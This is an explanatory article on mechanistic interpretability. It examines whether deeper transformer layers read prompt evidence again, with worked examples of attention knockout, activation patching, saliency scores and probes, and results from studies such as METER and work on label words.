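# Where language models gather evidence from the prompt, and whether later layers read it again

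## How evidence moves through a model's layers, and how researchers trace it

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. People often give a model a passage and ask a question about it. The facts needed to answer are at some positions in the prompt, while the answer forms at another, so the model has to move information between them. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of dozens of similar layers that run in order. The transfer therefore happens at particular layers, and researchers can find out which.

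Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models, disagree about whether later layers read the evidence in a prompt again. Some find that the model gathers the evidence into the candidate answers in what they call the shallow layers, those nearer the input, and that deeper layers do not go back to it. Others find that the last position of the prompt takes information from the source text in late layers. The question matters in practice because a model that makes little use of a passage will give answers that the passage does not support. In *METER*, a benchmark of causal questions about short passages, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced the flow of evidence to explain the models' errors.

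### A sample prompt

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) use the abbreviation CQO for prompts that give the context, then the question, then the options.

| Part | Text | Positions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Nora locked the keys in a blue box. On Sunday her brother carried the box to the attic. | Evidence tokens: "keys" and "box" in the first sentence, "box" and "attic" in the second, with the words that link them |
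| Question | Where are the keys? | |
| Options | A. cellar B. attic C. garage | Option tokens: the letters and the words after them |
| Cue | Answer: | Answer position: the colon |

The right answer is B, and it depends on both sentences. We learn from the first that the keys are in the box and from the second that the box is in the attic. The passage also includes "Blue" and "On Sunday", which aren't evidence because the answer would be the same without them.

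For simplicity, we treat every word as one token. Real models can split a word into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum". After the colon, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as a possible next token. Ok and Lee identify the model's choice by keeping only the logits of the option letters, converting them into probabilities and taking the largest.

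### What a layer does

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector for each position, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for the design that the Llama and Qwen models share. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$ they amount to:

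$$a_i^{\ell} = \text{Attention}^{\ell}\big(\text{Norm}(h_1^{\ell-1}), \dots, \text{Norm}(h_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$m_i^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\text{Norm}(h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\big)$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms one vector at a time. The new vector is the old one plus the attention output plus the MLP output. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, an early layer's output stays available to all later layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel in which information persists until a layer deletes it.

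The equations also show that information can move between positions only through attention. At the colon, the MLP and the normalisation take in only the vector at that position, while attention also takes in vectors from other positions. The method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) relies on this fact. If the prediction depends on information from another position, attention must have carried it.

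An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the stream at every position, a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ gives a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

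where $d$ is the length of the query vector and $M$ is a mask, explained below. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and writes the result into the stream at position $i$. To say that the colon "attends to" or "reads" the word "attic" is shorthand for this arithmetic. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of positions to read from is separate from what the head copies. A large weight $A_{ij}$ leaves open what the value vector contained.

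The mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. $M_{ij}$ is 0 when $j$ is at or before $i$ and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later positions get zero weight. Ok and Lee note that the vector at position $t$ is therefore a function of only tokens 1 to $t$.

In the sample prompt, the options come after the passage, so their vectors can take in the evidence. If the passage came last, the options' vectors could not take in evidence from it at any layer. The passage also comes before the question, so at any given layer the vector at "attic" is the same whether the question is about the keys, the brother or the day of the week. A deeper layer that reads "attic" again gets a more processed vector than an early layer did, but the question has not influenced that vector. Only positions from the question onwards can select evidence based on the question.

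Some newer designs replace part or all of this attention with other ways of passing information along the text, and Ok and Lee test several of these designs. This account holds for models that use standard attention throughout.

### The routes from evidence to answer

Information can reach the colon in several ways:

- Directly. At some layer the colon attends to "box" and "attic" in the passage and copies what it needs.
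- Through the options. The option word "attic" attends to the passage, and its vector comes to hold something like "this is where the box went". At a higher layer the colon attends to the options and picks up the letter of the one that fits.
- Through intermediate tokens. A word between the evidence and the colon takes in the evidence and passes it on. The question's "keys" could collect the location of the keys, for example, and so could a punctuation mark or the word "Answer".

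The options are also intermediate tokens, but they count as a separate route here because so much of the dispute concerns them. A model could use all the routes at once or chain them together. For example, the second "box" in the passage could take in the fact that the keys are inside, the option "attic" could read that information from "box", and the colon could read from "attic".

Each hop between tokens takes a layer, because attention at layer 8 reads the vectors that layer 7 produced. Information added to the option "attic" at layer 8 is therefore available to the colon from layer 9 onwards. A direct reading takes at least one layer, a route through the options at least two, and the chain through the second "box" at least three. "Later" here means higher in the stack within a single run of the model, not later in the text. A model that writes out its reasoning runs again for each new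 token, and each new token can attend to the passage at every layer.

### Three meanings of "revisiting" the evidence

The question "do later layers revisit the evidence?" runs together three questions with different answers.

One question is whether deeper layers attend to the evidence at all. In the literal sense they nearly always do, because softmax gives every unmasked position a weight above zero. The colon therefore puts some weight on "attic" at layer 30, just as it does at layer 3. It is more informative to ask how much weight the evidence gets, and relative to what baseline.

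Another question is whether that attention changes the output. A head may put a large weight on "attic" but copy a value vector that hardly alters the residual stream, or write something that no later step uses. The attention may also change the output too little to change the chosen answer. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.70 and C 0.20. The margin between them, the difference of their log probabilities, is about 1.25. If blocking the colon's late attention to the passage moves the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.35, the margin falls to about 0.45. The model still picks B, so a researcher who counts only right and wrong answers will record no effect.

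Late attention may contribute to the answer in a normal run without being necessary, because another route has already delivered the same fact. Some components also change their behaviour when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup heads", attention heads that normally play no part in a task but take it over when an experimenter disables the heads that usually perform it. In such a case, the model can still perform the task without a link that it normally uses.

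In the strict sense, re-reading occurs when a later layer attends to evidence tokens that earlier layers have already read, and this attention changes the answer. High attention weights alone do not establish re-reading. If researchers block this attention and the answer stays the same, that does not quite rule it out either.

### Blocking a link

Researchers trace evidence with two groups of tools, which Lincroft and colleagues call observational and interventional. Observational tools inspect the vectors and weights of an ordinary run, while interventional tools change something during the run and compare the outputs.

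Attention knockout is an intervention that blocks chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions at chosen layers. Geva and colleagues introduced it under that name for questions about facts that a model has memorised, and it applies directly to facts in a passage as well. For each chosen pair of positions, the researcher sets the mask entry $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity in every head at those layers, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and changes nothing else. The researcher then measures the change in the probability of the original answer or in accuracy over many prompts.

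Blocking a single layer seldom reveals much, because the layer above can fetch the same information. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a sliding window of layers, nine at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J. The choice of which positions to block matters just as much. If the colon is blocked from reading the passage, information from the passage can still reach it through the options, whereas blocking the options from reading the passage leaves only the direct route.

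Researchers also cut the link at different points, and the choice matters. For example, suppose one head at the colon gives weight 0.5 to "attic" in the passage, 0.3 to the option word "attic" and 0.2 to the colon itself, and a researcher wants to block the link to the passage.

If the researcher sets the raw score to minus infinity before the softmax, that link gets a weight of 0 and the softmax scales the other two weights to sum to 1. They become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the researcher zeroes the weight after the softmax instead, the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2, so the weights sum to 0.5.

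To see what this does to the head's output, let each value vector be a single number measuring support for option B: 2 for the passage word, 3 for the option word and −1 for the colon.

| | Passage "attic" | Option "attic" | Colon | Support for B that the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.7 |
| Blocked before the softmax | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 |
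| Zeroed after the softmax | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The blocked link contributed 1.0, and zeroing it afterwards removes that amount from the total. Blocking it beforehand also removes the 1.0 but doubles what the other two links contribute, so the total falls by only 0.3. With other numbers, this redistribution could exaggerate the link's effect instead. Both methods are valid, but they are different experiments, and the same link can look important in one and minor in the other.

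Researchers use both methods. Ok and Lee set the mask to minus infinity between options and context, and *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, does the same within a chosen band of layers. *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) explicitly describes the redistribution for a different kind of decoder. By contrast, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) multiplies the finished weights by a grid of zeros and ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, and Li and colleagues, in *METER*, also describe their blocking as setting entries of the attention matrix to 0.

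### Replacing a vector

Activation patching tests what a position holds, whereas knockout tests a link between positions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure, which needs two prompts that differ in one relevant fact. In the sample, the second prompt could say that the brother carried the box to the garage, which would make C the right answer. The researcher runs the attic prompt and saves its vectors, then runs the garage prompt and replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer moves from C towards B, the saved vector carried the difference between the two passages, and later layers used it.

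What a patching test measures depends on which position the researcher patches. Suppose the last word of the passage is "garage" in one run and "attic" in another, and the researcher replaces the "garage" vector after layer 10 with the one from the "attic" run. The first ten layers have already read "garage" from that position, but later layers can only read "attic". If the answer switches from C to B, the later layers were still using that position, either at the colon or at some token in between. If it stays C, the first ten layers had already copied the information the answer depends on to other positions. Repeating the test at each layer shows where the position stops affecting the answer. Patching the option tokens instead tests whether their vectors contain enough information to determine the answer. Ok and Lee do this by taking the option vectors from a prompt with the passage first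 and inserting them, in the upper half of the layers, into a prompt with the same material but the passage last.

The direction of the copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, which tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction is "noising", which tests whether the vector is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the option tokens and the question tokens both hold the location of the keys, and the model can produce the answer at the colon from either group, noising only the options leaves the answer unchanged because the question tokens still supply the location. Denoising either group restores the answer. If the model must instead combine two facts from different positions at the colon, and the corrupted prompt changes both, noising either position breaks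 the answer, and denoising only one fails to restore it.

An ordinary patch affects everything above it, so it cannot separate the direct route from the route through the options. Path patching can separate them because the researcher sends the replaced vector to only one chosen component and gives all the others the original.

Csordás and colleagues use two methods that are similar to patching but coarser. In residual erasure, they replace a token's vector at one layer with an average over many examples to find the last layer at which the model still uses information from that token. In layer skipping, they pass a layer's input directly to the next layer and measure how much the later computations change.

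### Estimating influence from gradients

A prompt of a few hundred tokens has tens of thousands of attention links in every head, too many to cut one by one. The saliency score estimates the effect of each from a single run. The researcher computes the loss $L$, which for a question with a known answer is the negative log probability of that answer, and its gradient with respect to every attention weight, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The score for the link from position $j$ to position $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

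$$I_\ell(i,j) = \sum_h \left| A_{h,\ell}(i,j) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}(i,j)} \right|$$

with the sum running over the heads $h$. The product has a simple reading. If the loss changed in a straight line, lowering a weight from $A$ to 0 would change it by $A$ times the gradient, with the sign reversed. The score thus approximates the size of the effect of zeroing a link after the softmax, without anyone zeroing it. A link with weight 0.5 and gradient 0 scores 0, however prominent it looks in a picture of the attention pattern. A link with weight 0.02 and gradient −10 scores 0.2.

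Wang and colleagues applied the score to this kind of question in work on prompts that teach a task by example. Their main formula sums over the heads and then takes the absolute value. A footnote gives the version above, which Li and colleagues also use and which takes the absolute value before summing. The two versions differ when heads make contributions of opposite sign. For example, contributions of +0.02 and −0.02 give 0 in the main formula and 0.04 in the footnote's version. Wang and colleagues report that the two give quite similar results.

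Li and colleagues compare whole parts of a prompt by averaging the score over all pairs of tokens between two segments. $S_{E \to O}$ is the mean score of links from the evidence to the option the model selected, and $S_{O \to T}$ is the mean score of links from that option to the answer position, which they call the target. Because these are averages per link, a long passage can have a low mean and still contribute a large total.

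### Reading a vector

A linear probe tests whether a given fact is present in a vector. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general scheme: a classifier $g$ learns to map the model's internal vector for an input to a property of that input. For the sample, a researcher would write thousands of prompts of the same form with the box in different places, and save the vector at the colon after layer 10. A simple classifier then learns to name the place from that vector:

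$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(W h_i^{\ell} + b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and the model stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts that weren't used to train it. If the place is always one of three, equally often, guessing is right a third of the time. Accuracy well above that means the vector contains the place in a form that a linear map can extract. Accuracy near a third means the place is either absent from the vector or present in some other form. Comparing accuracy across layers and positions shows where a fact first becomes available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

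The logit lens needs no training. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step early, to the vector after any layer:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

At the colon, it might show unrelated words at layer 5, the three option letters at layer 18 and a clear lead for B at layer 25, which would show where in the model the answer forms. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token may rank first at one layer and lose that rank at a later one, and that the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also covers the tuned lens, a variant that learns a separate transformation for each layer and applies it before decoding.

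### What counts as an early layer

Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer number means little by itself. Dividing it by the total number of layers gives the layer's relative depth. Layer 24 has a relative depth of 1.0 in a 24-layer model, 0.50 in GPT2-XL (48 layers), 0.67 in Qwen3-4B (36 layers) and 0.30 in Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers). Csordás and colleagues offer a reason to prefer relative depth to the layer number. When they trained linear maps between the layers of a smaller and a larger model, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

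Words such as "early", "shallow" and "late" can refer to different depths in different studies. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang and colleagues count layers 25 to 48 of GPT2-XL as deep, which starts just past the middle. In *METER*, Li and colleagues block "shallow" layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-4B, which extend to a relative depth of 0.67. A layer at a relative depth of 0.6 is therefore deep in the first paper and shallow in the second. If one study reports that a model gathers its evidence in shallow layers and another that it reads the source in deep ones, both may be describing the same relative depths.

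## The view that evidence settles in the answer options by the middle layers

On this view, the option tokens gather the evidence in the lower and middle layers and take in no more of it after that. In the upper layers, the answer position reads the evidence from the option tokens and selects an option. The idea began with a different kind of prompt, in which the model picks up a task from a few worked examples.

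### Label words in few-shot prompts

Wang and colleagues studied prompts that classify short texts, such as this one:

```
Review: A dull film that never ends. Sentiment: Negative
Review: I laughed all evening. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The acting saved it. Sentiment:
```

The two finished lines are demonstrations, and "Negative" and "Positive" are the label words. The model has to supply the label after the last colon, which is the answer position. Label words resemble the options in a multiple-choice question because they are the candidate answers and come after the text that bears on them.

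Wang and colleagues first computed saliency scores in GPT2-XL on four datasets covering film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue. They averaged the scores over three groups of links: from earlier words to the label words, from the label words to the answer position, and between all other words. In the shallow layers, links into the label words scored high and those from the label words to the answer position scored low. In the deep layers, the links from the label words to the answer position dominated. They proposed that label words act as anchors, which gather information from the demonstrations in shallow layers and supply it to the answer position in deep layers.

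To test whether the label words gather evidence from the text before them, they blocked those words from attending to it in either the first five layers or the last five. They did this in GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J, and measured how much the output changed. Label loyalty is the percentage of inputs for which the model gives the same label with and without the block. Word loyalty is the overlap between the model's five most likely next tokens with and without the block.

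| Model | Layers blocked | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | First 5 | 44.03% | 6.30% |
| GPT2-XL | Last 5 | 99.61% | 99.52% |
| GPT-J | First 5 | 62.13% | 53.77% |
| GPT-J | Last 5 | 99.01% | 97.76% |

The four datasets have two, six, four and four labels, so a model that picked labels at random would still match its original answer about 29% of the time. The 44% match rate is only about 15 points above that, which is a heavy loss. The loss also occurs early, since five layers reach a relative depth of only 0.10 in GPT2-XL and 0.18 in GPT-J. When the researchers blocked more of the deep layers, the effect stayed negligible. Blocking random non-label words did much less harm than blocking the label words in the shallow layers.

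Blocking removed information about the demonstrations, but it could also stop the model from predicting a label as the next token. In one news example, GPT2-XL with its first five layers blocked still ranked "World" above the other labels, but its most likely next tokens were a line break, "The" and "Google".

A second experiment gives better evidence for the role of the label words. Wang and colleagues ran the demonstrations through the model once and saved the vectors at the label words and at the formatting words, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They then deleted the demonstrations and had the model classify new texts with only the saved vectors to attend to, so no layer could return to the demonstrations. GPT-J still gave the same label as it did with the full demonstrations 89.06% of the time, a measure called loyalty, and its accuracy fell only from 56.82% to 55.59%. Loyalty was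 49.03% when vectors from randomly chosen other words replaced those at the label words, and 53.45% when the model had only the text of the labels and the formatting. So the vectors at the label words held most of what GPT-J needed from the demonstrations, and much more than the labels' own meaning. GPT2-XL did less well, with a loyalty of 79.47% and a fall in accuracy from 51.90% to 45.04%.

The evidence for the deep layers is correlational. At each layer, the researchers used the answer position's attention to the label words to predict the model's final label. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored about 0.8 in the deep layers. The researchers found the same overall pattern in LLaMA-33B when they replaced the sentiment labels with the letters A and B, which brings the set-up a little closer to a multiple-choice question.

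### What later studies confirmed and changed

Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, re-examined the account with newer models from the Llama 3 and Falcon families. They found that the text first comes together at the colon before the label word, which they call the forerunner token, rather than at the label word itself. They compared the vectors at each position with the output of a separate model built to summarise sentences as vectors. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the match at the colon rose until about layer 28, a relative depth of 0.35, while the match at the label words stayed poor. The label word then copies from the colon, and this copying fades after about layer 35. The copying happens in the same way when the label after the text is wrong.

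This gives three steps. Information moves from each text to its colon, then from the colon to the label word, and the final colon attends to label words whose contents resemble the new text. Cho and colleagues blocked each step in Llama 3 8B, starting from the bottom layer and extending the block upwards. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unblocked model's 68.55%.

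| Blocked link | Lowest 25% of layers | Lowest 50% | Lowest 75% | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −4.98 | −15.82 | −23.43 | −30.60 |
| New text to the final colon | −13.87 | −21.10 | −24.74 | −28.38 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label word | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.39 | −3.42 |
| Label words to the final colon | −5.14 | −10.03 | −11.36 | −10.22 |

As a control, they removed equal numbers of random links, which usually cost less than one point and never more than 3.3.

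The label row supports Wang and colleagues on timing. Extending the block from the lower half of the model to the top lowers accuracy no further, so the label words gather information in the lower half. But the total loss is only 3.4 points. If everything from the demonstrations had to pass through the label words, cutting them off from the final colon should also lower accuracy by 17.90 points, to its level with no demonstrations. The actual drop was 10.22 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that the three-step path dominates but that other paths run beside it, including one in which each colon reads the earlier colons directly.

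The first row fits the view less well. Blocking the colon from reading its text in the lower half of the layers caused a loss of 15.82 points, and extending the block to the top layer nearly doubled that loss. Cho and colleagues call the later layers' contribution unexpectedly high. Some of it may be compensation, since a colon blocked from its text in the lower layers can still read it in the upper ones, which would be unnecessary in a normal run.

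Separate evidence indicates that the lower layers gather enough information to classify the text. The researchers removed everything above layer 34 of Llama 3 70B and replaced the model's output step with a simple classifier that assigns each vector to the class whose average vector is closest. This classifier was right 84.27% of the time, compared with 83.24% for the same classifier on top of the full model and 66.19% for the full model's own answers. The information needed for the label was therefore available at a relative depth of 0.43, though the model's own answers did not fully use it.

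The newest study in this line, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), tests causes directly, and one of its models is the base version of the model that METER traces. Gao and Gao used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn what each label meant only from the demonstrations. They replaced the sentence before one label with a sentence of the opposite class and measured the change in the margin between the right label and the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the swap lowered the margin by 2.87. They then restored the original sentence and replaced only the keys at the label words, which later tokens match against, with those from the swapped prompt. Doing this in layers 22 to 30 of 36 lowered the margin by 2.35, about four-fifths of the full effect, so most of the sentence's influence reached the answer through the label word.

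Gao and Gao also found that in Qwen3-4B-Base, about twenty attention heads between layers 11 and 24 write the sentence's class into the label word, and heads in later layers read it from the answer position. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, they patched the label words one band of layers at a time. Patching layers 8 to 14 and patching layers 15 to 21 each shifted the margin by 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the full swap. Patching the band below shifted it by 0.02, and patching the band above shifted it by 0.04. The middle layers therefore matter most in both models. The writing is also spread across many heads, since disabling six of the heads identified as writers did no more harm than disabling six random heads from the same layers.

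The choice of labels probably explains why the label words look much more important here than in the ablation by Cho and colleagues. A model can often tell a positive review from a negative one without demonstrations, and Llama 3 8B answered correctly about half the time without any. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model can learn what they stand for only from the demonstrations.

### From label words to answer options

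Li and colleagues carried the account over to questions about a passage. Their benchmark, METER, has 4,145 passages of about 229 tokens each. Every passage comes with three multiple-choice questions, and every question has five options. For a passage about a heart patient, they could be:

- Causal discovery: what caused the poor blood flow to the heart?
- Intervention: what will happen if doctors reopen the blocked artery?
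- Counterfactual: would there have been less damage if staff had found the blockage at the first screening?

The answer to a discovery question is an event that the passage reports. The other two kinds of question require the model to infer something the passage does not state. To make sure that models need the passage, the researchers kept only pairs of events that three advanced models unanimously judged to have no causal link when shown the events alone. Each wrong option contradicts the passage, adds something unfounded, reverses cause and effect, or repeats a true but irrelevant fact.

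The researchers wanted to explain why Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell steeply from discovery questions to intervention questions to counterfactual ones. Without worked examples, the model got 87.03%, 53.47% and 43.26% of them right. People who answered a sample of 100 instances scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%.

Answer options differ from label words in their position in the prompt. A label word in a demonstration comes before the text to be classified, so that text can't influence what the label word stores. In METER's prompts, the options come after both the passage and the question, so they can select the evidence relevant to the question. They are therefore better placed than label words to settle the answer early.

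### The flow scores

To trace the evidence, Li and colleagues randomly sampled 500 instances and marked by hand the parts of each passage that the answer depends on. At every layer, they computed the mean saliency of the links from the evidence to the selected option, whether right or wrong, and from that option to the answer position. For comparison, they also computed the mean saliency of the links to the option from the rest of the passage and from the question, and of all remaining links.

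On discovery questions, the flows from the evidence and the question into the chosen option were both high in the shallow layers. On intervention and counterfactual questions, the flow from the question was still high there, but the flow from the evidence was much weaker. In the deep layers, the flow from the option to the answer position dominated for all three kinds of question. Wang and colleagues had found the same sequence for label words. According to Li and colleagues, the gathering of evidence levels off at around layer 24.

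Averaged over all layers, the scores for Qwen3-4B were:

| Flow | Discovery, right | Discovery, wrong | Intervention, right | Intervention, wrong | Counterfactual, right | Counterfactual, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to option | 0.1690 | 0.1247 | 0.1144 | 0.0936 | 0.1095 | 0.0988 |
| Rest of passage to option | 0.0945 | 0.1262 | 0.0858 | 0.0858 | 0.0805 | 0.0884 |
| Question to option | 0.2508 | 0.2163 | 0.2657 | 0.2378 | 0.2666 | 0.2281 |
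| Option to answer position | 0.4685 | 0.4941 | 0.5039 | 0.5457 | 0.5071 | 0.5452 |
| All other links | 0.0173 | 0.0387 | 0.0302 | 0.0371 | 0.0363 | 0.0395 |

Each column adds up to 1, so these are shares of a total, and a rise in one flow forces the others down. Part of the fall in the evidence score on wrong answers simply mirrors the rise in the flow from the option to the answer position. A fairer comparison is the evidence score divided by the score for the rest of the passage, which shows how strongly the chosen option favours the evidence over other text. Li and colleagues repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and their scores give these ratios:

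| Model | Discovery, right | Discovery, wrong | Intervention, right | Intervention, wrong | Counterfactual, right | Counterfactual, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.79 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.96 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.83 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

In the discovery columns, the three models have similar results. When a model answers correctly, a link from the evidence to the chosen option matters nearly twice as much as a link from elsewhere in the passage. When it answers incorrectly, the two matter about equally. Li and colleagues think this supports their error analysis, in which 55.41% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to discovery questions were true but irrelevant facts from the passage. They argue that the wrong parts of the text distract the model.

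The model's wrong choice could also be the cause of the weak links to the evidence rather than their result. An option that restates an irrelevant sentence will tend to have strong links to that sentence whenever the model picks it, whatever its reason. The scores describe the chosen option, so they can't show whether those weak links made the model choose badly.

In Qwen3-4B, the evidence score for correct intervention answers is still two-thirds of its value for discovery, and a third higher than the score for the rest of the passage. This suggests more reliance on the passage than Li and colleagues describe when they call it negligible for the harder questions. Their description fits Llama-3.2-3B better, where the preference for the evidence is slight and almost the same for right and wrong answers.

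### Blocking the options from the evidence

Li and colleagues used a masking test on Qwen3-4B to check the layer-by-layer pattern. They blocked the options from the evidence in the "shallow" layers 1 to 24 and, in a separate run, from layer 25 to the top. If the options have finished gathering evidence by layer 24, the first block should hurt performance and the second should not. The model has 36 layers (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), so the boundary is at a relative depth of 0.67.

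| Block | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 24 | Accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.579 | Little change, at about 0.53 | Little change |
| Layers 25 to 36 | No change | No change | No change |

The drop on discovery questions amounts to about 124 fewer correct answers out of 500. The same kind of block in the upper third of the layers did not change accuracy at all. Li and colleagues conclude that the model finishes aggregating evidence in the shallow layers, and that "deep layers do not revisit the evidence tokens for reasoning".

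Other studies agree with their result for the upper layers. Blocking the label words in the last five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J changed at most about 1% of labels, and in Llama 3 8B the label words lost nothing when Cho and colleagues extended the block into the upper half. In each of these models, the candidate answers did not need new input from the source text in the upper layers. The boundary in Qwen3-4B also falls at the layer where Gao and Gao's writing heads stop in the base version of the model, although they studied a different task with a different method.

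The test is less exact about when the options gather the evidence. The shallow block covers 24 layers, so accuracy would look the same whether the options took in the evidence by layer 10 or as late as layer 24. "By the middle layers" is therefore a fair summary only if "middle" includes layers up to two-thirds of the way through the model. The conclusion about deep layers is also broader than the test supports, because the answer position and all other tokens outside the options could still attend to the evidence.

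Li and colleagues attribute the flat results for intervention and counterfactual questions to the model making too little use of the passage and falling back on what it learned in training. This explanation fits the weaker evidence flow. It also fits the errors, since the most common wrong answers to these questions were unfounded statements. But the model may instead have received the evidence through tokens that the block did not cover.

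Li and colleagues also added the marked evidence to the prompt a second time, as a separate part, which raised the evidence flow into the chosen option in all three models. If Qwen3-4B made no use of the evidence on the harder questions, repeating it should not help. Its accuracy rose from 53.40% to 55.20% on intervention questions and from 45.06% to 46.40% on counterfactual ones, compared with a rise from 82.67% to 84.80% on discovery. These gains amount to between 7 and 11 questions in 500, so they are weak evidence, but they are similar in size for all three kinds of question. On intervention questions, Qwen3-4B also chose options that reversed cause and effect more often, 35 times instead of 22. Li and colleagues suggest that the repeated evidence draws the model towards options that mention the right events, even in the wrong order.

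## The broader view that upper layers need little from earlier tokens

METER's masking test left open whether the answer position reads the passage in the upper layers. A broader view, which would rule this out, holds that on any task a model first gathers what it needs from earlier tokens and then processes it at the current position. The upper layers would then need little from any earlier token, including the answer options. This partly conflicts with the view that the answer position reads the options in the deep layers.

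*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) is an early statement of the broader claim. The paper tested it by interfering with the vectors of earlier tokens and checking whether the model still answered well.

### Four ways to disturb earlier tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, on three text tasks. Those models did very badly at arithmetic, so they used Llemma-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, for that task. They did not train any of the models further. In each test they picked a layer $k$, disturbed the information that layers above $k$ could get from earlier tokens, and repeated the test for other values of $k$.

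| Manipulation | What changes above layer $k$ | What an unharmed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Every higher layer gets the earlier tokens' vectors as they stood after layer $k$ | The earlier tokens need no further processing |
| Noise | Random or shuffled vectors of the same size replace those of all earlier tokens | The model no longer needs to read the earlier tokens |
| Swap | The vectors for one word come from a different prompt | The model no longer needs to read that word's position |
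| Skipping attention | The layers run with only their MLPs | The current token needs nothing from attention |

Freezing and noise test different things, though they can look alike. Suppose a researcher freezes the prompt about Nora's keys after layer 16. The vectors for "attic" in the passage and for the option "attic" stop changing, so the option can't take in any more evidence. The colon's vector still updates normally, and the colon can read both words at every later layer. If the model still answers B, the passage and option vectors already held what it needed by layer 16, but the colon may have read them as late as layer 30.

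If noise replaced the contents of the earlier positions above layer 16, those positions would hold nothing about keys, boxes or attics, so a correct answer would have to come from information already gathered at the colon.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret in both cases. Upper layers may work badly on random vectors even if they needed no information from those positions. Skipping attention has a similar problem because it also removes what attention heads copy from the current token itself.

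### Results on four tasks

The text tasks used 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", 1,000 SQuAD questions whose answers are stretches of a supplied paragraph, and 100 news articles to summarise. The arithmetic task used sums and differences of two or three single-digit numbers.

| Task | Where freezing stopped doing harm | Where noise stopped doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | About layer 16 in all three models | The top 30% of layers in all three models |
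| SQuAD | About layer 20 in Llama2-7B, 25 in Yi-6B, 30 in Mistral-7B | Layers 25 to 27 in Llama2-7B, nowhere in the other two |
| News summaries | About layer 20 in Llama2-7B, the top layers in Yi-6B, nowhere quite in Mistral-7B | Scores stayed well below normal in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B |
| Arithmetic (Llemma-7B) | Layer 16 | The top 10% of layers |

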